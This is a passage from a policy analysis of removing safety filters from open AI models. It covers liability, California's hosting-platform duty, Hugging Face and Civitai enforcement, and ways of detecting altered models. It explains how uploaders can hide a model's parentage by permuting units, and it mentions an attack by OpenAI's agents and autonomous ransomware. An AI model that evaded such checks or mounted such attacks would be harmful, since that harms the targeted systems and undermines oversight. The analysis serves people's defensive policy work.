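B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P can stand here for how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose a training run costs $10 million. At the 0.83% overhead that O'Brien and colleagues estimated, filtering the data would add about $83,000 in computing costs. If filtering lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected benefit, P times L, would be $100,000, which is more than the burden and so enough to justify it. The $1 billion and one-in-10,000 figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate, but the rule gives a court something more specific to consider than whether misuse was foreseeable.

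By this standard, a developer of an image model would usually have to add a signature to a new decoder, because the burden is tiny. The standard would not require a defence such as TAR, which badly damages a model's ordinary ability and still fails against determined attackers. The only benefits counted for a better removable filter would be the accidents and casual misuse it prevents. The benefit of a worst-case test depends on whether the developer would delay or restrict the release after a bad result, so a duty to test needs to include some duty to act on the result.

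Duties on people who remove controls should apply only to those who have a harmful purpose or offer an unfiltered system to the public. A general ban would also cover people who remove controls for legitimate reasons, and it would be almost impossible to enforce on private computers.

Operators of public services are better targets for enforcement than private users, because they need a web address and often a way to take payments. The committee's analysis cites a case that San Francisco's city attorney brought in 2024 against the operators of nudification sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. People had visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. A court order against one popular site can stop more abuse than a fine for one private user, though operators can move abroad or return under another name.

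## What can hosting platforms do?

A hosting platform decides whether a model whose filter has been removed appears in search results, who can download it, and whether visitors can run it in a web browser. The platform can't stop people from switching off a filter on their own computers. Hugging Face has the most influence. According to AI Forensics, in July 2026 it hosted more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, the web applications that let people use a model without installing it.

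### California's duty on hosting platforms

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to place the disclosures described in California's AI Transparency Act. Assembly Bill 853 added this duty, which applies to any website or app from which Californians can download a system's "source code or model weights", whether or not they pay. The Act covers social media and file-sharing platforms only if they have more than 2 million monthly users, but it sets no minimum size for hosting platforms. The duty could therefore apply to a university that keeps copies of models on its own website.

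The duty covers only disclosures, so an image generator with no safety filter complies if it marks its images. The required disclosures also include a visible label if the user wants one (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Act's disclosure rules leave out text, so the duty should not affect the thousands of altered chatbots on Hugging Face.

It is unclear how the duty applies to weights hosted on their own. With many image models, the program that runs the model adds the mark, and the platform may not host that program. A court could decide that weights without a built-in mark break the rule, since the definition of a hosting platform mentions weights separately. Or it could judge the weights together with the program the developer recommends. The second reading is easier to comply with, because a mark in the weights can't record when someone made an image. But it would let platforms distribute weights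 that anyone can run without the marking step.

The Act does not define "knowingly". A court might require proof that the platform's staff knew a particular system lacked the disclosures, or it might count deliberate ignorance, such as discarding credible reports unread. Neither reading clearly obliges a platform to test every upload. A platform will find it hard to deny knowledge if an uploader advertises that a model leaves no watermark and somebody reports it, but it may never find out if the uploader keeps quiet. Testing also creates a legal risk that less careful platforms avoid, because the results give the platform knowledge. Legislators could correct this by protecting platforms that test uploads and act promptly on what they find.

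Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 abolished the Act's threshold of 1 million monthly users. This removes most of the basis for a platform to argue that it is free to host systems below that threshold because they have no disclosures to place. National Law Review notes an exemption until 2029 for systems designed primarily as assistive technology.

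SB 1000 does not appear to have changed the hosting duty. The version introduced in February did not amend the sections on the hosting duty or the penalties, according to BillTrack50. But the bill greatly increased the number of systems a platform may not knowingly host.

The penalty for hosting platforms is also uncertain. According to a California Legislature analysis of Assembly Bill 853, the Act's penalty of $5,000 per violation applies to the new duties, but the clause that counts each day as a separate violation does not name hosting platforms. The bill gives no reason for the omission. Legislators may have thought daily penalties too harsh for sites that hold millions of other people's files. The omission may also be a drafting error, since the bill defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform".

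Suppose a platform knowingly keeps an unmarked image generator online for 100 days, and 1,000 people download it. A provider that broke its own duty for 100 days would owe $500,000. The platform might owe $5,000 if the court counted one violation per model, or $5 million if it counted each download. A small platform that can't rule out the larger figure has a strong incentive to remove any model it has doubts about.

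### Hugging Face's rules

When someone uploaded a language model trained on posts from the internet forum 4chan in June 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy suited to deciding whether to host it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but was prepared to leave the model online if it had clearer warnings and if the web demonstration and one-click installation were removed, so that people with little technical skill would find it harder to use.

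Hugging Face updated its policy a year later. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value, both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes clauses in the current policy against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

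According to ConductAtlas, another clause requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result has usually increased that risk. Hugging Face could therefore act against many altered models without proving that their makers intended a crime. However, "appropriate steps" is vague, and many unaltered models also comply with requests for such material.

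Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend its owner's account. It also describes milder measures, such as making a model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, or restricting access to people who request it.

### How Hugging Face applies its rules

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Its uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts offered altered models for cyberattacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

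Part of the difficulty is that the hacking rule depends on purpose. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. But if the platform judges purpose mainly by the title, an uploader can republish the same weights, with the same abilities, under a new title. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its restrictions.

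The policy is much clearer on sexual deepfakes, but Hugging Face has struggled to enforce it there too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Their filenames were explicit, so the platform could have found many of them with a simple search. Vague rules can't be the whole explanation, because the company either did not look for these models or did not act on what it found.

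### Platforms and companies that run models for others

When someone uses a Space, Hugging Face's computers can run the model. The platform can then put a filter between the model and the visitor, which it can't do when someone downloads the model.

On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. It then used a language model to review the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had a filter for their outputs, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Most of that 3% used Stable Diffusion's old safety checker. AI Forensics warns that its automated review may have misclassified some applications, and a Space without a filter could still use a model that refuses. To test this, the researchers gave nine leading image-editing models one plainly worded request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture,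 and seven complied.

A filter for famous names would do little about this problem. AI Forensics ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week and recorded 1,081 different submissions, returning an error message instead of a picture each time. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people. An effective filter would have to assess the requested edit, regardless of who is in the picture.

AI Forensics reports that the EU's ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against such use. The operator of a general image editor therefore can't avoid the ban just by showing that the editor has another purpose. Responsibility is less clear when one person writes the application and a platform runs it. There is a good case for making both responsible, because the developer knows the application best and the platform can add a filter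 to thousands of applications at once.

California's hosting rule applies to downloads, so it does not cover a company that only runs models. Such a company may count as a provider if it "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system. Building a website around someone else's image model might be enough, but this is untested. Even as a provider, the company would only have to mark the images and could leave out a safety filter.

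Companies that sell access to altered chatbots have the same control over their models as Hugging Face has over its Spaces, and they can apply some filters without applying all of them. A firm that tests its clients' security may need the model to write malicious code, but it doesn't need sexual stories about children. The seller could turn off the hacking filter for customers whose identity and work it has verified, and leave the other filters on for everyone. A law could require this of all such companies.

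### Civitai and the models that moved

Civitai is a site where people share image models. Many are small add-on files that let a general image generator reproduce one person's face. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act.

Many of the models deleted from Civitai reappeared elsewhere. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting 5,000 AI models of real people made without their consent. Users had set up an archive website where people could look up a deleted model and find a copy on Hugging Face.

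The archive is good evidence that the files survived, but it doesn't show that as many people still use them. People could once come across these models while browsing Civitai, but now they have to know that the archive exists and look for a particular file. No published count appears to compare downloads on both sites before and after the ban, so the ban's net effect on the number of deepfakes is unknown.

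The case also shows that a site that depends on card payments can lose most of its income within days, much faster than a court could decide a lawsuit. This gives payment companies considerable power over subscription services that undress people in photographs. But they have little reason to examine individual models, and may find it simpler to drop a whole site along with its lawful material. They also have little influence over free downloads, which is how most altered models spread.

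### Recognising altered models among millions

A platform that relies on titles and complaints will miss uploaders who keep quiet. Automated checks could find some of their models.

The easiest check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a platform can block exact copies of anything it has already removed. The archive of Civitai's deleted models lets people search by hash, and Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find copies of those models. But changing a single weight produces a different hash.

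The platform can look for altered copies by comparing models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model stays close to its parent. If the parent has the weights (3, −4) and the altered copy has (3.1, −3.9), their cosine similarity is 0.9996. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so the similarity between their large tables of weights should be near zero. For random tables of 16 million weights, chance typically produces a similarity of about 1/√16,000,000, or 0.00025, so even a similarity of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a shared origin.

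An uploader can disguise a model's relationship to its parent by rearranging the units inside the neural network. The units have no natural order, so moving them together with their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. The weights no longer line up with the parent's, however, so the platform has to work out which units correspond before it compares the weights.

The same property provides a test of whether two models were trained independently. If they were, the order of the units in one model has nothing to do with the order in the other. The tester shuffles one model's units N times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If the original order produces a higher similarity than every shuffle, the probability of this happening by chance is at most

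p = 1 / (N + 1).

With 999 shuffles, p is 0.001, which is convincing for a single pair of models but far too weak for a whole platform. Checking 2.9 million models against 500 possible parents takes 1.45 billion comparisons, which could produce about 1.45 million false matches. The platform would need a much stricter threshold, and the test would still miss a model whose units someone had rearranged, unless the tester matched the units first.

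Checking files on this scale is feasible for at least one simpler task, finding malware. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян (2026)* reports that a single security researcher checked 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face for malware. He found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them, and published a tool that inspects model files without running them. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the platform also works with the company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download. But removing a model's refusals only changes the numbers in it and adds no malicious code for a scanner to find.

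A platform also can't tell from a model's ancestry whether its refusals have been removed, because a bank's customer service chatbot and a model stripped of its refusals can have the same parent. To tell them apart, the platform has to send both models harmful requests and compare their answers with the parent's. In Sokhansanj's tests, 50 requests were enough to show a large average difference between altered and unaltered models.

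Suppose such a test takes three minutes on a processor that costs $2 an hour to rent. Each test then costs 10 cents, and testing 2.9 million models costs $290,000. These prices are invented, and the largest models would cost far more to test. The platform could reduce the total by testing only new uploads and popular models.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than cost. If 400 of 100,000 models are altered, and the test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 380 altered models and 996 unaltered ones. If the platform first uses ancestry and keywords to select a group in which 10% are altered, about 91% of the models the same test flags are altered. Someone would still have to review the results before the platform removed any models.

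| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Exact copies of known files | Any file with even a small change |
| Comparison of weights | The likely parent of an altered model | Whether the change affected its safeguards |
| Behaviour test | Models that comply with harmful requests | Behaviour that the test requests do not trigger |
| Review of source code | Applications without a filter | Filters that run elsewhere |

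A behaviour test also has to cover the files that accompany the weights. In the malware case, attackers changed the template that formats users' requests so that the model began every answer with a dangerous command. A platform should therefore test a model with both the uploader's template and a standard one.

### Removal, migration and research

Code repositories must also decide what to host, because people use them to share applications and the tools that remove refusals. GitHub bans projects that are designed for, or even suggest, making child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. GitHub is more permissive with security research. It assumes good intentions and allows code that has both harmful and legitimate uses, but may restrict access in rare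 cases of widespread abuse. This distinction makes sense because defenders often need to study malicious software, whereas protecting people from fake nude images doesn't require an application that makes them.

Altered chatbots are harder to classify. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing ready-made models to everyone creates obvious risks. He also accepts that such models help professionals investigate security flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a popular tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in making that claim, and download counts can't confirm or refute it.

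Hugging Face itself needed a less restricted model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company tried several closed models before switching to an open one, which it could retrain quickly and run on its own computers. Defenders may need such models more often. Fortune (2026) describes the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind and reports that the security company Sysdig has since found autonomous ransomware targeting companies' trained AI models.

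The case is a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one for public copies with the refusals already removed, because a capable security team can adapt an ordinary open-weight model itself. But smaller teams and independent researchers may depend on ready-made copies, and a complete ban could harm them more than it harms criminals. If the files moved to obscure sites, hospital or university employees might not be allowed to download them, but criminals still could. The files might also escape the malware checks that a large platform performs.

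For general models without refusals, restricting access is therefore better than deleting every copy. A platform could leave them out of its recommendations and search results, turn off the web demonstration, and ask people who want the file to verify their identity and explain their work. Only asking users to accept conditions, as with the altered GLM-5.3, stops hardly anyone. Someone who passes a stricter check could still leak the file, but casual users would no longer come across it. Models made to sexualise a particular person without consent have no comparable research use, so a platform should remove them and block exact copies, even if some copies turn up elsewhere.
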